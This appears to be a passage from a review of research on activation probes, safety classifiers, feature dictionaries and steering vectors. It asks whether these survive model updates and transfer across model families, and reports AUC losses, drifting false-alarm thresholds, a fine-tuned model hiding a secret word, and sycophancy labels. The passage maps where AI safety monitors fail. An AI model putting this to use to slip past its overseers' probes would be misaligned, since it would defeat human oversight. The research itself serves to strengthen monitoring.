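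Tsatsos built 38 other directions in the same way as the safety direction, but from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median. Distillation rotated them by about as much as it rotated the safety direction. The size of the safety direction's rotation did not predict how the probe's AUC changed. The two smallest rotations, both about 17°, came with changes of +0.027 and +0.006, while the rotations of 30° to 35° in the four distilled models came with changes of −0.011 to +0.010. An auditor would therefore learn little about whether the old probe still works by measuring the angle between two models' safety directions, and running the probe on labelled prompts takes hardly more effort.

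### A probe that moves well and reads the wrong thing

A probe can keep its AUC on every successor and still respond to something other than harm. One check is to train a classifier on the prompt text alone, without the language model. The best of several that Tsatsos tried used counts of short character sequences and reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. Prompt length alone gave 0.508. The probes' lead was expected because XSTest is designed to make word counting fail, but it shows that they use more than vocabulary on that test.

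On OR-Bench, the same text classifier scored 0.640 and the base models' probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. Llama's probe led by only 0.03, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped. The harmless half of OR-Bench consists of prompts that sound dangerous, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of them at their default threshold. They flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips. Much of what they detected was therefore the appearance of harm. If Tsatsos had used only ordinary instructions as the harmless class, every probe would have had an AUC above 0.94 and the test would not have revealed this problem.

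Transferring a probe unchanged can't stop it from misclassifying alarming prompts as harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a change in the kind of text harmed probes far more than a change of model. The probes distinguish AI-written German texts from human ones, a task on which classifiers based on word frequencies did as well or better. Probes trained on newspaper articles tended to give short human-written chat messages higher scores for AI authorship than AI-written ones. Yet probes on the text of these same messages carried over from base models to their successors with almost no loss.

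### The same ranking with fifteen times as many false alarms

The rise in false flags on the distilled models points to a weakness that AUC doesn't measure. Suppose a probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If an update raises the score of every prompt, harmful or harmless, by 1.3, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the threshold now flags 15% of the harmless prompts.

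Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged after 16 public model updates, which included chat versions of base models, new releases of the same chat model and single stages of further training. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

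The false-alarm rate rose most between Mistral-7B v0.1 and its chat version, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The filter had become much stricter, and it also caught 79% of the harmful prompts instead of 40%. AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Between two versions of the Mistral chat model, the filter became less strict. The false-alarm rate dropped to about a twentieth of its earlier value, which would have looked like good news to users, but the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%. AUC again changed by less than 0.01.

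Changes in the average and spread of the probe's scores on harmless prompts explained most of the change in false alarms. In 57 of 63 cases, an estimate calculated from those two numbers was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change. Recalculating the threshold on stored harmless prompts requires no new labels, and it returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine comparisons in the study's first phase.

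Tsatsos's finding that probes can be reused after distillation and instruction tuning applies to how the probes rank prompts. The ranking is enough to pick the hundred most suspicious conversations for review, but an automatic filter also needs a threshold that fits the new model.

### Collapse under simulated drift

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude the opposite of Tsatsos in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They hold that even tiny changes in a model's representations destroy a safety classifier, and that developers must retrain it after every update. But they added artificial noise to the activations of an unchanged model rather than updating one.

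They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and recorded the activations at the last token in two Qwen models. They scaled each vector to length 1 and trained a logistic regression, which had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90. To simulate an update, they replaced each test vector u with

u′ = (u + ε) / |u + ε|,

where every coordinate of ε is an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Below σ = 0.01 the AUC fell by less than 5%. At σ = 0.02 it was down to about 0.50. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors came with a confidence above 0.8.

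The paper equates σ = 0.02 with a turn of about 1°, which would make the collapse alarming. The angle follows from the length of the noise vector. With d coordinates, each with an expected square of σ², that length is about σ√d. A random vector in a space of many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given one, so u and ε form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and

tan θ ≈ σ√d.

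The activations in the study had 896 or 1,024 coordinates.

| σ | Angle for d = 896 | Angle for d = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17° | 18° |
| 0.02 | 31° | 33° |
| 0.028 | 40° | 42° |
| 0.15 | 77° | 78° |

At σ = 0.02, the noise turned the vectors by more than 30°. An angle of 1° would be right if 0.02 were the length of the whole noise vector, but it is the typical size of each coordinate. Turning a vector by 1° in 896 dimensions would take a σ of about 0.0006. An estimate in the paper's appendix supports the larger angle. It puts the squared length of the noise at dσ² = 0.36, which corresponds to a turn of about 31°.

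The experiment tested a large disturbance, but it may be a realistic one, because real updates can also move activations a long way. In Tsatsos's preliminary run, the activations for a prompt in the distilled models had an average cosine of 0.79 to 0.96 with those in the base model, which corresponds to angles of 16° to 38°. The probes kept working after distillation, even though it seems to have moved the activations about as much as the noise that ruined the toxicity classifier. This comparison is rough, because a few very large coordinates can dominate such cosines.

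The difference is probably due to how the activations move. Independent noise moves each prompt's activations in a different random direction, so two nearly identical prompts can get very different scores, which disrupts the ranking. A retrained network applies the same computation to every prompt, and the activations of similar prompts tend to move together. A movement common to all prompts changes the false-alarm rate, as in Shire and Kim's updates, but not the ranking.

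Sahoo and colleagues also simulated drift by adding the same small vector to every test embedding, and they report that AUC again fell to around 0.5. This is hard to explain. Adding one vector to all the embeddings shifts every score by the same amount, and scaling the embeddings back to length 1 should barely alter the order of the scores, so AUC should hardly have changed. Something else in the set-up may have contributed to the collapse, which weakens the case that the noise alone caused it.

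Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may produce a different kind of drift, and say that its size in deployed systems is unknown. Their warning about confidence is more convincing, because logistic regression turns any score far from zero into a confident prediction, whether or not the score still means anything. A developer therefore can't rely on falling confidence to reveal that a probe has stopped working.

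### Real fine-tuning and the place where the probe reads

Real updates can also seriously damage a probe's ranking. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) took probes from two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Some updates quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

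Quantisation was nearly harmless, with only 1.9% of 840 cases losing 0.05 AUC or more. After LoRA fine-tuning, 43% of cases lost that much, and about 14% ended with an AUC below 0.70. Fine-tuning a quantised model was worst, with 54% of cases losing at least 0.05 AUC.

The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, the share of large losses was 57% for personal information, 36% for harmful requests and 8% for a probe trained on XSTest. One reason may be that some of the fine-tuning taught the model to remove personal information from texts, which could have changed the activations the privacy probe used.

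Probes retrained on the updated models regained a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the two classes were still separable, but along a different direction. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running both versions of the model on the same prompts, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and giving the mapped activations to the frozen probe. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought it back above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that two maps of this kind preserved AUC but often left the false-alarm rate far from its target, so a repaired probe may still need a new threshold.

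Small LoRA updates harmed the probes more than DeepSeek's distillation did, which is surprising at first. The studies differ in many ways, including the choice of layers and the amount of training data, but the most notable difference is the token positions they used. Tsatsos and Shire and Kim averaged activations over tokens of the prompt's text. Duan read activations only at the last token of a prompt in chat format. That token comes after the user's text, just before the model begins its answer.

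Laubrock compared probes that read the text itself with probes that read the last position, in six base models and their chat or reasoning versions. He measured separation as the distance between the two classes in units of their spread. Moving a probe that reads the text between the base and the final model reduced separation by at most 0.15 units on average at any depth. For probes that read the last position, the average reduction in the upper third of the network was 0.7 to 1.9 units. If a probe separates the classes by 2 units on the model it was trained on, its AUC is 0.92. A loss of 0.15 units lowers the AUC to 0.90, while losses of 0.7 and 1.9 units lower it to 0.82 and 0.53.

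Many of the text probes scored so close to perfect that a small loss would not have shown. The short chat messages were hard enough for a loss to show, and the largest loss on them in any model was 0.16. Laubrock also standardised each model's activations with that model's own means and standard deviations, which makes transfer easier than applying the probe with nothing changed. Losses still occurred at the last position.

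The pattern makes sense because a model's answer is produced at the last position, so training that changes the answers has to change what happens there. The model's processing of the text can stay much the same. After post-training, even native probes became less accurate at the last position on at least one set of texts in four of the six families, so some of the information there had been lost or become harder to read.

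This gives a developer a reason to build a probe on the user's text if the probe is meant to outlast the model. But a probe for what the model is about to do, such as lie or refuse, may need the positions where the model forms its answer. In a small check of 12 cases, Duan found that probes on the model's responses lost an average of 0.08 AUC, compared with 0.03 for probes on the prompt.

### Dictionaries of features

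A sparse autoencoder is more general than a probe. It learns a dictionary of many thousands of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each feature means. Training a dictionary takes far more data than fitting a probe, so reusing an existing dictionary is more attractive.

The usual test replaces a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measures how much of the model's ability to predict the next word remains. Tsatsos describes a 2024 test in which a dictionary trained on the base model Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of this ability in the chat model, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. The comparison excluded unusually large activations, fewer than 1% of the total, which the transferred dictionary reconstructed badly.

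The same approach failed for Gemma v1 2B, where the base model's dictionary preserved only about 25% in the chat version. The two models' weights differed much more than is usual between a base model and its chat version. Sharing a base model is therefore not enough for a dictionary to carry over if later training changes the model too much.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 series. Their dictionaries were 7% to 8% worse at reconstructing a chat model's activations on chat text than a base model's on ordinary text. Switching to chat text accounted for about 5%, and switching to the chat model for only 2% to 3%.

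Features may change meaning even when the reconstruction is still good. Galichin and colleagues looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that respond more to harmful requests than to harmless ones. Only 5 of the 64 strongest in the chat model were also among the 64 strongest in the base model. They then combined each set of 64 into a direction and removed it from the chat model's activations. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's features, but only to about 70% with the base model's. The dictionary was still usable, but a list of "harmful request" features compiled on the base model would have missed most of those that control refusal in the chat model.

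A tool trained on a model's predecessor can work better than one trained on the model itself. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, studied "readers", which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then asked readers to name the word. In one set of these copies, a reader trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the word in 94% of cases. The rate was 35% for readers trained on the copy that was hiding the word, and 71% for readers trained on a copy with a different secret.

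The secret word was present throughout the native reader's training, and the reader had apparently learned to leave it out of its answers. A simple probe could still find the word in the reader's own activations. Anyone who used the native reader as the baseline would have scored the transferred reader at well over 200% and might have concluded that something was wrong with the transfer test.

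## Probes moved between model families

A successor model inherits much of its predecessor's activation layout, but models that different developers trained from scratch have no layout in common, so a probe copied from one to another performs at chance. Developers can still transfer the probe if they run both models on the same unlabelled sentences and calculate how one set of activations maps onto the other. Alpman and Altun moved probes between six models this way, and those that detected a property of the prompt lost very little performance. Probes that predicted the model's own behaviour lost more, partly because two models may behave differently on the same prompt.

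### Why copying the weights fails

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, so a probe built for one also runs on the other. Bakker and Louizos tried this on six sets of multiple-choice questions, with probes for the option the model was about to choose and for the correct option. The copied probes averaged an AUC of 0.48, compared with 0.97 for probes on their own model. Individual results ranged from 0.20 to 0.70. An AUC of 0.20 means the copied probe ranked most pairs the wrong way round, which can happen when its direction is essentially arbitrary in the new model.

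Training doesn't determine which position in an activation vector represents which information. Apart from details of normalisation, a network would produce the same text if we rotated all the activations at one layer and adjusted the neighbouring weights to match. Two separately trained networks could therefore represent the same information along different axes.

### Fitting a rotation from shared sentences

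To find out how the axes correspond, we can give both models the same sentences, called anchors. The sentences need no labels and can be about anything. Let each row of a matrix A be the first model's activations for one sentence, and let the same row of B be the second model's, after subtracting each model's average. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix R that minimises

‖AR − B‖, subject to RᵀR = I,

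where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The condition allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve distances and angles, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which uses the method to align a model's activations for other languages with those for English, gives the solution. A singular value decomposition splits the product AᵀB into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has non-negative numbers σᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The best R is then UVᵀ. To see why, expand the squared error:

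‖AR − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀAᵀB).

Only the last term depends on R. The trace in it equals the sum of σᵢzᵢ, where the zᵢ are the diagonal entries of the orthogonal matrix VᵀRᵀU. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the sum is largest when every zᵢ is 1, which happens when R = UVᵀ.

Here is an invented example with four sentences and two activations per model.

| Sentence | First model | Second model |
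|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

The product AᵀB has the rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0), and its decomposition gives an R with the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). R is a quarter turn that maps every activation in the table exactly. A probe with weights (1, 0) in the first model becomes (1, 0)R = (0, 1) in the second. For sentence 1, the original probe gives a score of 2 in the first model, and the moved probe gives the same score in the second. A probe copied with its weights unchanged would give 0.

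Once R is known, developers can calculate the new weights in advance, so the moved probe takes no more compute to run than any other linear probe. They can also reuse R for every probe at the same pair of layers.

The textbook version requires both models' activations to have the same width. Alpman and Altun use a variant that also works between different widths, but it only connects directions along which the anchors vary. After centring, 600 anchors span at most 599 directions, while the models' activations have between 2,560 and 4,096 dimensions. Any information the probe uses outside the anchors' directions is lost.

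### Six models and thirty pairs

Alpman and Altun started with two Qwen and two Gemma models, then added Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, which gave 30 ordered pairs of an old and a new model. The anchors were 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The probes used activations 60% of the way through the network, at the last position of a chat-formatted prompt. Probes reused unchanged at that position often failed after ordinary fine-tuning, but here the fitted map could correct for the difference between the models.

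Most of the probes were mean-shift probes, whose direction is the average activation of one class minus that of the other, with nothing else to tune. The table gives median results on four tasks: telling harmful from harmless requests (hh-rlhf and XSTest), hard from easy maths problems (MATH-500), and true from false answers (TruthfulQA). The AUC columns cover the 12 pairs among the first four models.

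| Task | AUC, moved probe | AUC, native probe | Retention, first 12 pairs | Retention, 18 added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.978 | 0.980 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| XSTest | 0.970 | 0.976 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| MATH-500 | 0.776 | 0.787 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.824 | 0.873 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

On the first three tasks, which concern properties of the prompt, the probes retained about 94% to 99.5% of their performance. The added pairs are the better evidence because each includes at least one model from a family that was not in the first experiments. Despite its high retention, the maths probe is a weak detector in either form.

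A text classifier needs no transfer, so a moved probe should at least outperform one. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful and harmless requests, a word-frequency classifier and a classifier built on a small language model both had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.95 for the moved probes. Adding 100 harmless words to malicious prompts reduced the small language model classifier's detection rate by 84 percentage points, but reduced the moved probe's by only 3. On test prompts that resembled the training prompts, the text classifiers did slightly better than the moved probes.

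As with successors, the angle between a moved probe and a native one is a poor guide to whether the moved probe still works. The moved and native maths probes had a cosine of about 0.13 (an angle of roughly 83°). If the two classes formed round clouds, a probe at that angle would have an AUC of only about 0.54. But real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so two nearly perpendicular probes can still rank prompts about equally well.

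Some transfers were also much worse than the median. Alpman and Altun moved probes from one model to a second and then to a third, as a developer might over two upgrades. The median chain kept at least 95.7% of what a direct move from the first model to the third achieved, but the worst kept only 47%.

### Other ways of connecting two models

Earlier work had moved probes between different sizes of the same model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained linear maps with an added offset between a smaller and a larger model from each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 series. To test a map, they ran a text through the small model up to a middle layer, mapped its activations into the large model, and had the large model finish the computation. GPT-2 medium then predicted the next word about as well as GPT-2 small does,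 but worse than it does on its own, because the map can only transfer information already in the small model's activations.

Chen and colleagues used a Pythia-70m probe on Pythia-160m by mapping the larger model's activations back to the smaller one and applying the old probe there. On average over eight datasets, it was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Sparse probes, which use at most 50 features from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, also worked on most datasets, but did badly at recognising programming and human languages. Retraining these probes on the same mapped features restored their accuracy, so the map had preserved the information but the old weights no longer suited it. The paired models shared training data and a tokenizer, and Chen and colleagues left tests between families to later work.

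Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. They fitted the maps between models on 12,800 neutral texts using ridge regression, which allows any linear map but penalises large entries. Probes for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment retained 81% to 91% of the native probes' performance in all 12 combinations of model pair and concept. The native probes were close to perfect, so this ratio may overstate how well the probes transferred. The moved probes kept 65% to 79% of the distance between the classes. Mapped steering vectors usually kept less of their effect than the probes did.

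Bakker and Louizos describe each example by its angles to a few hundred anchors and train the probe on this list of angles, so they don't need to fit a map between models. Each position in the list refers to the same anchor in every model, whatever axes the model uses. Between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the average AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for copied probes. In their safety tests on six models, they chose which model's probe to move by testing each one on the other models, and retention was 85%.

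In a direct comparison by Alpman and Altun, logistic probes moved by rotation had a median AUC of 0.82 over the four tasks, compared with 0.71 for Bakker and Louizos's method. But the comparison used SQuAD sentences as anchors for both methods. Bakker and Louizos designed their method to take anchors from the task's own training data, and it might have done better with those.

### When the label describes the old model's behaviour

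A harmful request is harmful whichever model receives it, so its label remains correct when the model changes. But a label that records what the old model did may be wrong for the new one.

Alpman and Altun tested moved probes on sycophancy. Their prompts stated a user's opinion about a claim, and the label recorded whether the model changed its answer to agree with the user. Across four models, logistic probes had an AUC of 0.82 when native and 0.62 when moved, while mean-shift probes had AUCs of 0.78 and 0.71. The moved logistic probes kept about 38% of the native probes' AUC above chance (0.5), and the moved mean-shift probes kept about 74%.

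To find the cause, they first kept the old probe on the old model and scored it against the new model's labels. Any loss at this point must come from the labels, because the probe hasn't moved. Any further loss after the move comes from the direction. The table shows the results on prompts where the user's opinion contradicted both models' answers.

| Test | AUC, mean-shift | AUC, logistic |
|---|---|---|
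| Old probe, old model, old model's labels | 0.913 | 0.907 |
| Old probe, old model, new model's labels | 0.800 | 0.715 |
| Moved probe, new model, new model's labels | 0.798 | 0.527 |

Nearly all of the mean-shift probe's loss came from the labels. The models gave in to the user, or held firm, on the same prompts 69.8% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

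The value here was 0.26, so about 59% agreement would have arisen by chance. The old probe still predicted fairly well when the old model would give in, but those predictions were often wrong for the new model, and a better map could not have corrected them.

The logistic probe lost about as much from the move itself as from the labels. On all 300 test prompts, where the models agreed more often (κ = 0.53), the labels accounted for only 31% of the mean-shift probe's loss. The exact shares are uncertain because the experiment covered just 32 claims.

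Some behavioural probes transfer well. Sadeghi and Becker trained a probe to predict whether a model would fail to answer a question correctly in six attempts. The models they tested failed on moderately similar sets of questions (κ = 0.56 to 0.65), and moved probes retained 89% to 96% of their performance. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a maths solution, whether its final answer would be correct. Across four models, moved probes had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for probes trained on the model itself. The moved probe's AUC was only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, which was not among those four. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B reached about 0.79, so the information was present in the model's activations but the moved probe did not detect it.

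A probe trained to detect a property of the input can also end up detecting the model's behaviour instead. On two-choice TruthfulQA questions, probes for the correct option worked on most of Bakker and Louizos's models but fell to chance on Llama-3.2-3B, whichever model they came from. One possible explanation is that the probes had learned to detect the option the model was about to choose. In a model that is usually right, that is nearly always the correct option, but Llama-3.2-3B answered only 56% of these questions correctly, little better than chance. Bakker and Louizos don't test this explanation, but across all their trivia tests, probes transferred much better to models that answered more accurately.

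### The most accurate probe on the old model

Developers normally choose between versions of a probe by accuracy on held-out data from the original model. This can favour a version that transfers worse to other models.

Alpman and Altun compared a range of probes controlled by a setting γ. Setting γ to 1 gives the mean-shift probe, which uses only the difference between the class averages. Setting it near 0 gives a discriminant probe, which also gives extra weight to directions in which activations vary little within each class.

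A discriminant probe gives extra weight to directions with low variance, which helps on the original model but can hurt after transfer. Suppose the classes differ by 1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 2, and by 0.2 along another with a standard deviation of 0.2. The second direction separates the classes better despite its smaller gap. The discriminant probe relies mainly on it and has an AUC of 0.79, while a mean-shift probe relies mainly on the first and has an AUC of 0.64. Now suppose the map to a new model matches the first direction correctly, but the second no longer separates the classes. The discriminant probe's AUC drops to 0.56 because most of the variation in its score is noise from the second direction, while the mean-shift probe's AUC stays at 0.64.

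The same weakness appeared in real models. In all 120 combinations of model pair and task, directions with a large spread tended to match better across models than those with a small spread. The TruthfulQA results show how this affects selection.

| γ | AUC on the original model | AUC after the move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.853 | 0.602 |
| 0.1 | 0.904 | 0.645 |
| 0.5 | 0.929 | 0.739 |
| 0.9 | 0.931 | 0.813 |
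| 1 (mean-shift) | 0.873 | 0.824 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 1 lowered the original AUC from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised the transferred AUC from 0.81 to 0.82. That gain in transfer is small, but a developer who had tried only 0.1 and 1 would have picked 0.1 for its higher original AUC and ended up with a transferred AUC of 0.645 instead of 0.824. More training data didn't solve the problem, because with γ fixed at 0.1, going from 30 to 300 examples raised the original AUC from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered the transferred AUC from 0.72 to 0.62.

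On the other three tasks, the mean-shift probe was also the best or joint best of these versions on the original model, so there was no conflict. However, mean-shift probes don't always transfer best. On a prompt-injection test (prompts with hidden malicious instructions) whose wording differed from the training data, moved mean-shift probes had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.83 for moved logistic probes.

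Developers with access to several older models can test each model's probe on the others and move the one that does best. In Bakker and Louizos's tests, this raised the AUC on BeaverTails, one of their safety datasets, from 0.81 to 0.86 without any labels from the new model. Alpman and Altun average the moved probes from several families, which closed about 44% of the gap to a native probe on TruthfulQA.

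### A map that fits better but transfers worse

A map that predicts the new model's activations better can still give worse probes. Alpman and Altun compared the rotation with five more flexible maps, including ridge regression and two neural networks. All five matched held-out anchor sentences better than the rotation did but gave worse probes on all four tasks. Using more anchors didn't change this. With 20,000 anchor sentences, ridge regression explained 66% of the variance in held-out activations, while the rotation explained 41% even after the best uniform rescaling. The moved probes had an average AUC of 0.870 with ridge regression and 0.891 with the rotation.

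A map can reduce its prediction error by shrinking directions it can't predict well, which can distort a probe. About 97% of the variance in the SQuAD activations lay in the strongest quarter of directions. Ridge regression kept about 88% of the signal in that quarter but only 12% in the weakest quarter. This matters little for reconstructing ordinary sentences, but a probe may need the weaker directions. About 40% of the native maths probe lay outside the strongest quarter. If a probe gives equal weight to one strong and one weak direction, shrinking them to 0.88 and 0.12 turns it by 37°. A rotation scales all the directions it covers equally, so it can't distort the probe in this way.

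*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained on different languages. In all 36 language pairs, a flexible linear map reconstructed the activations with lower error than a rotation, but the rotation was better at finding the matching text in the other language. It ranked the right text first 11 percentage points more often on average.

The choice of anchor sentences also matters. When Alpman and Altun replaced the 600 SQuAD sentences with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and other languages, the mean-shift probe's AUC on the prompt-injection test rose from 0.78 to 0.89. Using 5,000 SQuAD sentences instead raised it only to 0.85. On the four main tasks, the mixture made almost no difference.

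### Resetting the threshold

A moved probe with a good AUC still needs a threshold, and the texts used to set it matter as much as the probe. The threshold set on harmless prompts from a prompt-injection dataset was meant to flag 5% of safe prompts but flagged 31% of those in XSTest, which contain many alarming words that raise their scores. The native probe had nearly the same problem, so most of the extra false alarms came from the change of text rather than from moving the probe.

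Alpman and Altun then set the threshold on one half of XSTest's safe prompts and tested it on the other. The median false-alarm rate was 5.0%. This would happen with any probe, even a useless one, because a new safe prompt from the same source is as likely as any other to score in the top 5%. Developers therefore have to compare probes by how many unsafe prompts each one catches at that false-alarm rate. The native mean-shift probe caught 86% and the moved one 81%, but a moved logistic probe caught only 51%. With only 125 prompts in each half, the measured false-alarm rate exceeded 10% in about one split in twenty, so a real filter would need a larger sample.

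A small drop in AUC can mean that a probe misses many more unsafe responses. In Bakker and Louizos's test on BeaverTails, AUC fell from 0.95 for native probes to 0.86 for moved ones. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the share of unsafe responses caught fell from 82% to 64%.

### How many labels a moved probe is worth

Alpman and Altun also trained native probes on small numbers of labelled examples to see how many it took to match a moved probe. Four or fewer were enough on XSTest, and the paper estimated 19 for hh-rlhf, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for MATH-500. These numbers are rough, and another calculation in the same paper gives 28 for hh-rlhf and 13 for TruthfulQA. To match an average of probes from several families, a native probe needed more than 64 labels on hh-rlhf and MATH-500, but only 6 on XSTest and 27 on TruthfulQA.

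When the labelled texts still exist, Alpman and Altun usually prefer retraining because it takes few resources. They also tried adjusting the moved probe with a few new labels. With up to 16 labels, the adjusted probe clearly outperformed both a native probe and the unadjusted one on only one of the four tasks.

Measuring a moved probe's AUC on the new model takes labelled examples, and a few dozen of these could train a probe directly on that model instead. Moving a probe is therefore most useful when a team needs a monitor before it has labelled examples to run through the new model. For a behaviour such as sycophancy, the old labels describe what the old model did, so the team would also have to record what the new model does.

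## Steering methods on other models and after further training

Unlike a probe, which only reads a model's activations, a steering vector changes them to change what the model writes. People make two claims about reusing steering. The first is that the method works on other models if researchers build a new vector for each one. The second is that a particular vector keeps working after further training or on a different model. Da Silva and colleagues tested the first claim on up to 36 models and found large differences in how well steering worked, even between similar models. In tests of the second claim, the vector's effect ranged from fully preserved to completely reversed, sometimes within the same experiment.

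### Making and applying a steering vector

The usual recipe starts with two sets of prompts, one that brings out the behaviour (D⁺) and one that doesn't (D⁻). Researchers run the model on both sets, record the activations h(x) at one layer, and subtract the averages:

v = (mean of h(x) over D⁺) − (mean of h(x) over D⁻).

Suppose a model has only three activations per layer, with averages of (2, 5, 1) on requests for brief answers and (1, 5, 3) on requests for long ones. The brevity vector is the difference, (1, 0, −2). The second activation has the same average in both sets, so steering doesn't change it. The vector includes every average difference between the two sets, intended or not, so if the requests for brief answers are also more polite, it will contain some politeness.

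To steer the model, researchers multiply v by a strength λ, usually after scaling v to length 1, and add the result to the activations at that layer. A negative λ pushes the model away from the behaviour. Using a steering vector therefore requires choosing a layer and a strength, and both may need to change on another model.

### DoLa on ten models

One of the three methods that Da Silva and colleagues tested, DoLa, doesn't use a vector. It tries to make answers more factual by comparing the model's final layer with an earlier one. Multiplying an earlier layer's activations by the model's output matrix gives the probabilities the model would assign to the next token if it stopped there. DoLa picks the candidate layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. It then scores each plausible token by

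log (final probability / earlier probability),

so tokens whose probability grew most between the two layers gain an advantage.

The original study of DoLa reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models from seven families and tuned its settings for each. They tested the models on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common falsehoods, and scored them by MC2, the share of probability a model gives to the correct answers. DoLa raised the MC2 score of Llama 7B from 0.41 to 0.52 and that of Pythia 6.9B from 0.37 to 0.52. It lowered the score of Qwen 2 7B from 0.58 to 0.51 and that of Qwen 2 72B from 0.63 to 0.46. The other six models changed by at most 0.01. But on a second test of factual accuracy, DoLa lowered Pythia's score from 51% to 48%.

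About half of the gain that the first study reported for Llama 7B disappeared when the calculation was corrected. The study had reported 0.64 because it added up raw scores without converting them to probabilities, which can favour or penalise longer answers.

DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually, so that a correct answer gains more probability across the layers than a wrong one. Suppose the final layer gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.4 and the right one 0.3, while an earlier layer gives them 0.3 and 0.05. The wrong answer's probability has grown by a factor of 1.3 and the right one's by a factor of 6, so DoLa corrects the mistake. But if both answers had a probability of 0.001 at the earlier layer, their probabilities have grown by factors of 400 and 300, and DoLa still favors the wrong answer.

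Da Silva and colleagues plotted these probabilities and found something closer to the second pattern. The probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed near zero through most layers and then rose at the same layer. The researchers hypothesize that this is why DoLa fails on most models, but they have no experiment that isolates the cause.

### Function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models

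The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, try to replace the solved examples in a prompt. A function vector is a sum of attention-head outputs, like the antonym vector described at the start. A task vector is simpler, consisting of one layer's activations from a prompt with five solved examples. Researchers put these in place of the activations for a new prompt without examples.

Da Silva and colleagues tested these methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They built new vectors for each model and each of 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation to and from English. They compared each model's accuracy with steering to its accuracy with five solved examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of model-task combinations that reached each level.

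| Share of five-example accuracy reached | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, tuned | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

With default settings, function vectors came close to the five-example accuracy in only a fifth of the combinations. Tuning raised this to about half, but required trying 64 pairs of strength and number of heads at every layer. The table uses the best result for each combination, so it is an optimistic estimate of what a developer would get with settings chosen in advance. Even with tuning, about a quarter of the combinations didn't reach half of the five-example accuracy.

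The tuning also shows why default settings transfer poorly to other models. Function vectors are based on the idea that a few attention heads carry the information about a task. The original study found that about ten heads were enough in GPT-J. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, about 10% of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Translating from English generally took more heads than translating into English. The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks, and some models didn't respond to steering at any layer.

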